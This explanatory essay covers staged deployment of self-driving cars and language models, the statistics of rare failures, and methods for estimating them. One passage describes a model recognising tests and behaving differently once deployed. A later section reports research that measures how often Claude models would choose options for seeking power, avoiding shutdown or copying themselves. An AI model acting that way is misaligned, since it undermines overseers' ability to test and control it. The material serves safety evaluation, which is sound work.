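# Failures that pass every stage of a staged AI deployment

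## How staged deployment works and what its gates assume

Staged deployment means releasing an automated system in steps, each of which gives it more effect on the world or less human supervision than the last. A developer first tries the system in simulation, then runs it alongside the real task without letting it act. Next the system acts while a person watches, then acts alone within tight limits, and finally acts alone at scale. To move from one stage to the next, the system must pass a test or meet a criterion, called a gate. Makers of self-driving cars follow this sequence most explicitly. Developers of language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, follow a looser version.

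Staged deployment is meant to catch mistakes early, before they can do much harm. But at each gate, the developer uses the system's behavior in one stage to predict its behavior in the next, where conditions are deliberately different.

California law sets the order of the road stages. Under rules announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough.

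| Stage | What the system receives | Do its actions take effect? | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Invented scenes and recorded drives | Only inside the simulator | Engineers, with nobody at risk |
| Shadow mode | Live sensor data | No | A human driver, who does all the driving |
| Supervised deployment | Live sensor data | Yes | A trained driver in the seat |
| Limited autonomy | Live sensor data, from a small fleet or area | Yes | Remote staff, who can advise or stop the car |
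| Full autonomy | Live sensor data, from the whole service | Yes | Remote staff, with nobody on standby for each car |

### Simulation

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US states, bases its simulated test scenes on recordings from public roads and closed courses, and on situations its engineers invent. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that the company simulates millions of miles a day. The engineers measure collisions, broken traffic rules and trips the car fails to finish. When other road users cause an emergency, they compare the software with a model of an alert human driver in the same situation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the gate for that comparison as a minimum passing score for each group of scenarios.

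A simulator contains only what its builders modeled. If the simulated car stops within thirty meters on a wet road and the real one needs forty, the software could pass every wet-braking scenario and still hit something in the first heavy rain. Waymo's engineers guard against this by checking simulated braking against real braking on a closed course, but they can only check properties that someone thought to model.

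Roboticists call the mismatch between simulator and world the "reality gap". In *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, MazraehKhatiri (2026) tried to narrow it with field data. His tool reproduces a recorded run in simulation and searches for harder variants of it. At ANYbotics, which makes four-legged inspection robots, the tool exposed faults that manual testing had missed, and the company adopted it as a gate before each release. This is decent evidence that field recordings improve simulators, but the improvement is smallest for situations unlike any that a robot has already met.

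### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software gets live inputs and its developer records its decisions without carrying them out. In a letter to regulators quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said that features run in the background of customers' cars "without actuating vehicle controls". Tesla had hundreds of thousands of such cars and could draw on billions of miles of driving. Engineers mostly measure disagreement between the software and the driver. According to the trade site 42HOW, the usual understanding is that the software keeps comparing its own decision with the driver's, and a mismatch triggers an upload. A mistake that the software and driver share therefore triggers no upload. Before moving to the next stage, a developer wants the two to disagree rarely, or the software to have made the better decision when they do.

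The drawback is that the system's choices never affect what happens next. If the software would have moved into the left lane but the driver stays put, the sensors keep reporting the view from the original lane. The test can't show whether a van on the left would have braked, or whether the software could have handled a van that did not. *Bridging the Gap between Open Loop Tests and Statistical Validation*, a paper on running automated driving functions in parallel with human drivers, calls this an "open loop problem". Because the software's output never feeds back into its input, small errors can't compound during the test.

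Shadow miles also don't seem to count toward passing California's gates. The state counts autonomous miles driven under a testing permit, and Tesla stated in its letter that its shadow-mode cars had not driven in autonomous mode as California law defines it. Waymo's published sequence has no shadow stage. Its staff drive a new area by hand, and then the software drives with an operator on board. The closest equivalent is log replay, in which engineers run new software against old recordings and model how other road users would have responded. Replay closes the loop between the software's actions and those responses, but it relies on a simulator and so misses whatever the simulator omits.

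### Supervised deployment

At this stage, the software drives and a person can take over. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the test driver has to watch the road, the vehicle's response and the automated system's handling of the driving task, and be able to take over immediately. Waymo (2022) reported that, after simulation and closed-course tests, it drove over 2.7 million miles this way in San Francisco in a single year.

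The DMV's gate out of this stage includes both a numerical requirement and a data requirement. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a late draft of the testing rules, requires the manufacturer to report miles, collisions, hard-braking events and system failures when it applies to remove the driver.

When a test driver takes over, no one can observe what the software would have done next. If a car rolls toward a cyclist and the driver brakes, the record shows a takeover and no collision. The software may have been about to brake anyway, or the driver may have prevented a death, and no one can tell which from the record. The number of takeovers also depends on the driver, since a cautious one will often step in unnecessarily, while a relaxed one will step in rarely and mostly when the danger is real.

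Waymo simulates the seconds after each takeover to estimate whether a crash would have followed. Webb and colleagues consider this method highly credible because the software under test really was driving until the takeover, though they concede a fair degree of uncertainty about how people react. California used to collect reports of every disengagement, meaning every switch out of autonomous mode, but stopped because the DMV considered the counts to offer no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers now report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system. The new count is cleaner but narrower, since it might well leave out a takeover in which the car was working as designed but had planned a bad maneuver.

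Human supervisors may also be unreliable. In *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles*, written for the research organization MITRE, LaCelle (2021) argued that people make poor safety drivers because they need time to work out what is going on, and that a staged rollout that relies on them might not be feasible. His main worry was untrained car owners. Waymo trains its operators and manages their fatigue, which answers part of the objection. These measures don't solve the problem of missing outcomes, which would remain even with a perfect supervisor.

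### Limited and full autonomy

In the next stage, the cars run without a human driver. Developers now limit risk by capping exposure, the amount of operation in which a failure could occur. They restrict the number of cars, the streets, the weather and often the passengers. When Waymo prepared to remove its specialists from freeway trips, it was to have its own employees ride first, according to a company statement in Automotive Testing Technology International. Early driverless mileage was tiny, making up 74,000 of the more than 20 million self-driving miles Waymo had logged by September 2020, or less than 0.4 percent.

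Full autonomy here means that no person approves individual actions or stands ready to take over each unit. Waymo calls this "rider only". People can still be involved in other ways. The DMV's draft testing rules distinguish a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives information or new goals and can bring the car to a stop. A car with a remote driver assigned to watch it is still under supervision. Waymo uses only assistants. According to its 2020 account, the software contacts them when it detects something unexpected and never depends on them for anything urgent. If the software misjudges a situation without detecting anything unexpected, it may not contact anyone. On-call engineers can restrict part or all of the fleet, but they generally act after some sign of trouble has reached them.

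"Deployment" also has a different legal meaning. In California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it covers use by the public or commercial service outside a testing program. A car can therefore count as deployed even if it still needs a driver, while an empty car on a test permit does not.

To pass the last gate, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles, half of them driverless. The manufacturer submits its safety case and a year of data on collisions, hard braking and immobilizations (cases where a driverless car got stuck). The DMV must then find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out that the rules don't define this phrase. The mileage requirement sets a minimum amount of testing, and the DMV judges what the testing showed.

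Waymo's internal gate is a good deal more elaborate. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria, among them:

- the predicted collision rate per million miles, by severity, against a benchmark from human driving
- behavior near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
- improper stops and stranded cars
- cybersecurity
- the handling of known bugs and open risks

They publish no pass marks. Senior staff weigh the criteria together, and one bad indicator seldom blocks a release, although single events have done so. A safety board then approves the release and its terms, which cover how fast it spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive, and how those miles are divided among cities. The line between limited and full autonomy is therefore less clear than it appears in the table, since a service without a driver may still have a mileage cap.

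A staged deployment can grow enormously after its early stages. In early 2020, Waymo gave between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week around Phoenix. In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, it reported more than 450,000 a week across four states, over two thousand times as many. Part of the growth came from new areas such as San Francisco, where Waymo began again with a specialist behind the wheel before going driverless.

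### The language-model version

A language model moves through a similar series of releases, and developers vary the order and the names.

| Step | Nearest road stage | What the model receives | Do its outputs take effect? | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release tests | Simulation | Questions and mock tasks from testers | Only in the test environment | Testers |
| Internal use | Supervised deployment | Employees' real work | Yes, mostly inside the company | The employee, before using the result |
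| Release to a few users | Limited autonomy | Requests from selected customers | Yes | Users, and the developer by cutting access |
| General release | Full autonomy, for agents that act without approval | Whatever the public sends | Yes | Users in their own sessions, and the developer by withdrawing the model |
| Monitoring | Field monitoring of a fleet | Logs and complaints from real use | They already have | The developer, after the fact |

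Developers measure test scores and rates of harmful or wrong answers before release, and also track user reports and misuse afterwards. The gate is usually the developer's own judgment that those results are acceptable for releasing the system to the next, larger group.

The parallel with cars fails in one respect, because a language model's number of users and its freedom to act can be changed independently. Removing the driver from a car also removes human approval. But millions of people can have access to a model that takes no action until somebody approves it, and a single company can let an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) change the company's systems unattended.

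GitHub's *Safe Rollout* is guidance on gradually expanding what an automated workflow can change. The workflow first only writes reports, then previews the changes it would make, then makes real changes to a disposable copy, and finally changes the live system. GitHub calls the copy stage "shadow evaluation", but the preview stage is closer to what carmakers mean by shadow mode, because nothing takes effect. GitHub recommends the copy stage for testing permissions or simultaneous runs, which a preview can't test.

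The blind spots carry over too. Pre-release tests contain only the requests that testers thought of. When an employee rejects faulty code, it never runs, so nobody finds out what it would have broken. Shadow mode fails especially visibly in conversations, as the engineering blog tianpan.co explains in *The Shadow Deploy That Proved Nothing* (2026). The new model drafts a reply to each message, but the customer sees and answers only the old model's reply. Each draft can look fine even if the new model would have taken far longer to solve the customer's problem. The blog recommends having another model play the customer for about ten turns or, better, exposing a very small number of real users to the new model. A related method, deployment simulation, restarts real past conversations with the unreleased model.

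### What every gate takes for granted

Promotion from one stage to the next rests on four assumptions, and a different kind of failure breaks each.

A gate assumes that the test included enough trials to reveal failures. But a failure that needs an unusual combination of circumstances may not occur during the test, so a clean record is weak evidence that it won't occur later. LaCelle argued that proving safety by miles driven would take an unachievably large distance, with no change to hardware or software along the way. California's 100,000 miles can screen out a car that drives badly every day, but they are very unlikely to reveal a fault that appears once in ten million miles.

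Staged deployment also assumes that one unit's record predicts the fleet's. This assumption doesn't hold for failures that appear only when many copies run at once. The copies share software and services, so one trigger can stop them together, and they can get in each other's way. California's mileage minimum is a total, so ten cars driving 5,000 miles each satisfy it as well as one car driving 50,000. Waymo does account for the planned size of the fleet when it estimates collision risk. But multiplying a per-mile rate by more miles works only if the rate stays constant as the fleet grows, and even then the result is an average, which doesn't distinguish fifty cars stopping over a year from fifty stopping on one evening.

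Gates rely on the trial period being a fair sample of what comes later. Drift breaks that assumption when inputs, users, surroundings or the system itself change until the old results no longer apply. LaCelle noted that a software update alone can invalidate earlier miles, and Waymo requires a new readiness decision for each software upgrade. Covington reports that California requires new mileage and paperwork when a manufacturer makes any of seven specified changes, which range from the level of automation to the days of operation; for a deployed light vehicle, the requirement is 25,000 miles. Changes in the surroundings, such as a new kind of scooter gradually becoming common in a city, do not trigger these requirements.

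Finally, the gates assume that the system behaves the same whether or not anyone is observing it. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize that it is being tested, can break this assumption by behaving well in the test and differently afterwards. More testing helps at least somewhat with rare events, but here it may only produce more good results, since the model can behave well in every extra test it recognizes.

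## Why a clean test record says little about rare events

How many trials a gate needs depends on how rare the failure is. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, where a trial might be a mile, a conversation or a prescription. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances in another, these probabilities multiply. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then:

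(1 − p)^n

A system with a 1 percent chance of failing each trial has a 37 percent chance of completing a hundred trials without a failure.

A developer with a clean record has to work backward from the record to the failure rate p. The usual method is to find the highest p at which a clean record would still have a 5 percent chance, the conventional cutoff for plausibility. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n clean trials the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

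This bound means that a system with a failure rate above 3/n would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of such tests. The true rate could be far lower than 3/n, or zero. The bound does not establish a 95 percent chance that the rate is below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

### A million conversations

If a language model has a fault that appears once in 10 million conversations, a developer who tests it on 1 million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the fault. Over a billion conversations after release, the fault would appear about 100 times.

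The clean test is also compatible with a much higher failure rate. By the rule of three, it bounds the rate at 3 per million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The developer would need 30 million clean conversations to lower the bound to one in 10 million. In general, if a system gets k times as much use in deployment as in the test, a clean test is compatible with up to about 3 × k failures.

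### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died in crashes in 2013, which comes to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

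The same formula gives much smaller distances for the more common outcomes, using Kalra and Paddock's rates for human drivers:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | About 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | Under 4 weeks |

California's minimum of 100,000 test miles is well below even the mileage in the bottom row. If a car drove that far without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 3,000 per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

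A good car could also easily fail the 275-million-mile test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance and have only a 5 percent chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would pass about 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74 percent. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a developer would have to run the test until about 96 people had died. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

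Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016, so they could cover the required miles much sooner. Assuming five miles a ride, Waymo's 450,000 rides a week would cover 275 million miles in a little over two years. But those miles are driven with paying passengers, after the decision to remove the driver, so they can only show afterward that the decision was right.

### Five hundred acne patients

A recent medical pilot has a gate with much smaller numbers. In October 2026, the Utah company Nolla Health began a state-authorized pilot in which an AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward.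 In the third, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

If the AI makes no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three bounds its error rate at 3 percent. If it makes none through the 500th case, the bound falls to 0.6 percent. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would make the total about 600 and the bound about 0.5 percent. An AI that just meets the agreement target, with physicians rejecting 5 of its first 100 prescriptions, could have a true disagreement rate of about 10 percent.

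The adverse-event target has a different weakness in the first stage. If physicians catch a dangerous prescription before it reaches the patient, it causes no adverse event, so a count of zero depends on their review as well as the AI's prescribing. The second stage is the first to test the AI's prescriptions without that protection.

Monthly sampling will also miss most rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a harmful mistake in one of every 1,000. The monthly sample of 200 prescriptions has about an 18 percent chance of including at least one mistake. Reviewing every reported side effect should help catch mistakes that patients notice.

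None of this makes the pilot reckless. A bound of 0.6 percent may be adequate for a mild skin condition and a short list of creams, though it would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

### Ultra-low failure rates

Engineers worked out the limits of this kind of testing decades ago for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their mathematical arguments apply to any system judged only by its inputs and outputs, including a neural network.

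*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from requirements such as a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper calls software "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. Human drivers are fairly close to that threshold, with about one death in 3.7 million hours at 25 miles per hour, so a car three times as safe would count as ultrareliable.

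Butler and Finelli then examined three possible ways around the problem.

One approach is to project the failure rate from past repairs. Testers fix each bug they find, measure how much the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to about 0.08 percent after the sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Each remaining bug causes failures less often than the last, so most of the testing time would come near the end.

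Redundant versions of a program can share mistakes that testing is unlikely to reveal. Suppose three teams write separate versions, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about once in 3 billion hours. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program failed together on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If shared mistakes made two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test probably wouldn't reveal it. The same caution applies when a developer uses one language model to check another, because the two may also share mistakes.

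The last way around this problem, testing faster than real time, works for some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if software receives one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they could verify the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years. They dismissed this for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to language models, because a developer can run millions of conversations in parallel, so reaching 30 million clean ones mostly takes money. But someone has to decide whether each answer was right, which, as Butler and Finelli noted, often takes longer than producing it.

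Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, so that every rate seems equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run cleanly for a year has an even chance of running cleanly for a second year. By the same reasoning, a model with a million clean conversations has about a 0.1 percent chance of getting through the next billion without a failure. (Developers can also use this reasoning to argue for expanding in small steps.)

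Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, was somewhat more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The two positions are compatible, since testing can support a claim of one failure in ten thousand trials, but a claim of one in a billion is much harder to support.

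### The long tail

So far p has stood for a single failure rate. In practice, a system handles many situations that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of its work. Because of this long tail, fixing every failure found in a test can leave the system almost as dangerous as before.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of road hazard that a car can't handle, each of which occurs once in 10 million miles. Together they occur once in 10,000 miles. A 100,000-mile test would run into about ten of them, nearly all different. If engineers then fix the car's handling of all ten, about 990 kinds remain, and the failure rate falls by about 1 percent.

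The engineers can't count the hazards they haven't met, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, comes from Alan Turing, and his wartime colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. To estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new type, they divide the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of cases. In the example, 10 hazards were seen once in 100,000 miles, which gives an estimate of one new hazard per 10,000 miles. The true rate for the 990 unseen hazards combined is almost identical.

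Suppose type i occurs with probability q on each trial. The chance that it does not occur in n trials but occurs in the next one is q(1 − q)^n. The chance that it occurs exactly once in n trials is nq(1 − q)^(n−1), which is nearly equal to the first expression when divided by n. This holds for every type, whatever its probability, so it also holds for the sum over all types, even if we don't know how many exist.

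This gives a useful warning sign at a gate. If two cars each finish 100,000 miles without a crash, and one still meets new kinds of situation every day while the other hasn't met one for weeks, the first car's record is weaker evidence of safety. But the estimate covers only how often new situations arise, and a system may handle most of them well. If it mishandles one in fifty, a new situation every 10,000 miles means a failure every 500,000 miles on average. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the cases, since "cyclist carrying a ladder at dusk" may still count as new years after "cyclist" has stopped doing so.

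### What the formulas assume

All these calculations rest on conditions that real tests rarely meet in full, and breaking them usually makes the clean record weaker.

The upper bound on the failure rate assumes that trials are independent. If 20 testers each write 50 variations on one idea, the developer has 1,000 conversations but perhaps little more evidence than 20 would give. In that case the upper bound is about 14 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for 1,000 independent trials. Test miles driven on the same few streets aren't independent either.

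The test inputs must also resemble those the system will receive in service. If a hazard is ten times as common in service as it was in the test, the bound on failures from that hazard is ten times too low. A car that has driven only in dry weather has no trials in snow, so n is zero for failures caused by snow.

A clean test record shows only that reviewers noticed no failures. If they catch only half of all failures, the upper bound on the overall failure rate doubles to about 6/n. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an earlier pilot in Utah, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions. ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's renewal decisions, and that agreement rose to 97 percent after a second physician's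 review. The second review lowered the apparent error rate from 9 percent to 3 percent with no change in the AI. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, which is reassuring, but such reports include only incidents that someone recognized.

Finally, the system has to stay the same throughout. Strictly, n goes back to zero with every software change. A fleet that drives 2 million miles a month and updates its software monthly never has more than 2 million miles on its current version, however long its total record. Most engineers would find this too harsh, since an update to the parking software probably has little effect on how the car handles freeways. But that is a judgment about the code, and it can't be derived from the formula. Waymo's recalls over failures that came back after a software fix are a reason to make that judgment cautiously. Procedures can also change.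 The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months and lets Nolla and the state amend the safety protocol during that time if all parties sign.

### Near misses and engineering knowledge

Developers can fairly object that they also have data on near misses and minor failures, which are far more common than serious ones and so give usable numbers sooner. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If the same ratio held for driving software, a developer could demonstrate a low crash rate within a few million miles and infer a low death rate from it.

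A low crash rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate, because the ratio of deaths to crashes can differ between self-driving cars and human drivers. Suppose a self-driving car crashes only a fifth as often as people do, at 38 crashes per 100 million miles, because it almost never bumps into anything in slow traffic. If its rare crashes happen at full speed and one in 30 is fatal, it causes about 1.27 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than human drivers cause, even though its crash record looks excellent.

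Near misses are good evidence about failures that build up through visible steps. A car that brakes later and later for pedestrians will make hard stops before it injures anyone, and a coding agent that tries to delete a live database without permission leaves an error message. Some newer methods use these graded warning signs to estimate the rates of rare failures from far fewer trials. But a model that gives a wrong dose only when a particular drug name appears in a particular language may behave flawlessly until it fails.

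Knowing how a system works can provide better evidence about rare events than a clean test record. Nolla's AI handles only topical treatments, and KSL reports that anything else goes to the company's clinicians. That restriction limits how badly a patient could be harmed, even before any trials. By contrast, the pilot's clean record alone would be compatible with 600 serious harms in the next 100,000 patients. Hardly anyone would expect that many from acne cream, because of what doctors already know about it.

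Earlier tests are weaker prior evidence. Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. If the system got every case right, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the error rate of 0.03 percent, one-twentieth of the pilot's bound. But Fadul didn't give an error count, and a test on prepared cases can't include everything that live patients do, such as sending blurry photos or forgetting to mention an allergy.

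Littlewood and Strigini accepted that prior knowledge counts. But they pointed out that an engineer can finish a feasible test very confident in an ultra-low failure rate only if they were already very confident before it began. Most of the assurance then comes from the argument made before the test, which also needs checking. For a brake circuit, that argument can rest on physics and a design that engineers can inspect. Developers of a neural network usually have much less to start from, because the network learns its behavior from data and nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

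## Estimating rare failures from few trials

A developer who can't run more trials can use importance sampling, which means staging dangerous situations far more often than they really occur and then correcting the estimate for the difference. Researchers have used it on both driving software and language models. Extreme-value forecasting instead measures how close each trial came to a failure and extends the trend to a much larger number of trials.

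### Importance sampling

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and a self-driving car hits one in ten of these pedestrians. The crash rate is then one in a million trips, so an engineer would have to simulate about a million ordinary trips to see a single crash.

Instead, the engineer puts the pedestrian in half of the simulated trips. In 1,000 trips, the pedestrian appears about 500 times and the car crashes about 50 times. This 5 percent crash rate is 50,000 times too high, because the simulation makes the pedestrian 50,000 times too common. So the engineer counts each crash as 1/50,000 of a crash. The 50 crashes add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 trips gives the correct rate of one in a million.

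In general, let P(x) be the real probability of situation x, and q(x) its probability in the test. After n trials drawn from q, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed on trial i and 0 if it didn't. The estimate is right on average because situation x appears in the test with probability q(x) and is weighted by P(x)/q(x), so the q(x) cancels and leaves P(x).

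This works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation where the system can fail. Suppose that on one trip in 50,000 a truck drops its load in front of the car, and the car always hits it. The true crash rate is then 21 in a million. If nobody has put falling loads into the simulator, the estimate stays at one in a million no matter how many trips the engineer runs, and nothing in the results looks wrong.

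A very small q(x) is nearly as bad. If the simulator drops a load once in a million trips, each resulting crash has a weight of 20. A test of 1,000 trips then has a 99.9 percent chance of including no falling load, which leaves the estimate 21 times too low. If a load does fall and cause a crash, that one crash raises the estimate to about 2 percent, which is nearly a thousand times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many such tests, but the engineer runs only one.

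Statisticians look for this problem by checking whether a few weights are much larger than the rest. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that this check covers only the failures the sampler produced. A sampler can therefore pass the check while missing most of the risk.

### Accelerated driving simulation

In real traffic, a crash often depends on what several drivers do over many seconds, so inserting one hazard isn't enough. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control when the surrounding cars make hostile moves, such as cutting in. Most of the time, those cars drive as people do in recorded traffic. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby car makes a hostile move. The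 weight of a drive is the product, over every time step, of each move's natural probability divided by its probability in the test. Moves the network doesn't alter contribute a factor of 1, so the weights stay manageable if the network rarely intervenes.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress in a comparison test, because almost every moment in traffic is harmless and contains no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues deleted the harmless moments, 99.3 percent of all time steps in that test, and trained the network on the rest, hence the word "dense" in the title.

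On a simulated two-lane highway, their test car crashed in about 1.6 of every 10 million drives of 400 meters. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent takes about 30 crashes, or 190 million ordinary drives. With the trained traffic, the same precision took 91,000 drives on average, about 2,100 times fewer. In an unusually thorough check, the team also ran more than 200 million ordinary drives and got matching crash rates, both overall and by type of crash.

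They then put a real car on two test tracks and fed virtual traffic to its software. They needed 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, and reported a speed-up of around 100,000 times. They presumably calculated the comparison figures of over 20 million ordinary drives per track, so this larger speed-up is less certain than the one in simulation.

Later work has mostly tried to make the traffic more realistic. *TeraSim* (2025) makes crashes more frequent in open-ended traffic, without scripted scenes. The recordings contain too few crashes to teach a simulator how people cause them. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues therefore give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the rates of different human errors until the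 mix of simulated crashes matches real accident statistics.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the framework to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Autoware crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and showed 6 of 14 basic driving competencies. The result is useful, but measuring the crash rate hardly required accelerated testing, since 10,000 ordinary miles would have produced about 30 crashes. The 2023 simulation is better evidence about cars close to passing a deployment gate, because its test car crashed only about once in 1.6 million miles.

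The way Liu and colleagues choose which car to make hostile also has a weakness. They score each possible move by how often drivers make it and how likely it is to cause a crash, but they estimate the crash risk with a model of human driving instead of the software under test. A situation that people handle easily but the software doesn't would get little or no boost, so it would come up about as rarely as in ordinary simulation. Such situations may be common, since Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90 percent of self-driving crashes happened with no unusual road conditions or dangerous behavior beforehand.

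### Forecasting from the worst queries

A language model's answers vary, so a query that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one tomorrow. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to measure risk in tests where nothing went wrong. They call a query's chance of producing the bad output its elicitation probability, and forecast how high that probability will go among many more queries:

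1. Collect a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability p. The direct way is to sample many answers and count the bad ones.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. Among n queries, about one should score above the point where S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Convert that score back to a probability.

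The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which ln S falls in a straight line.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 1,100 and the tenth highest is 1 in 22,000. If the developer samples one answer per query, the test will almost certainly show no failures. For these two queries, −ln p is 7 and 10. On the fitted line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor, here 0.7, each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For the worst of 10,000 queries, −ln p should be 4.9, a probability of 0.7 percent. For the worst of 100,000, it should be 3.4, a probability of about 3 percent.

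To study misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities. To study misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied the developer's standing instructions instead of the questions.

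| What they forecast | Test size | Forecast size | Average error, in powers of ten | Error of a simpler log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance that at least one answer is the harmful sentence | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing the misaligned option | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

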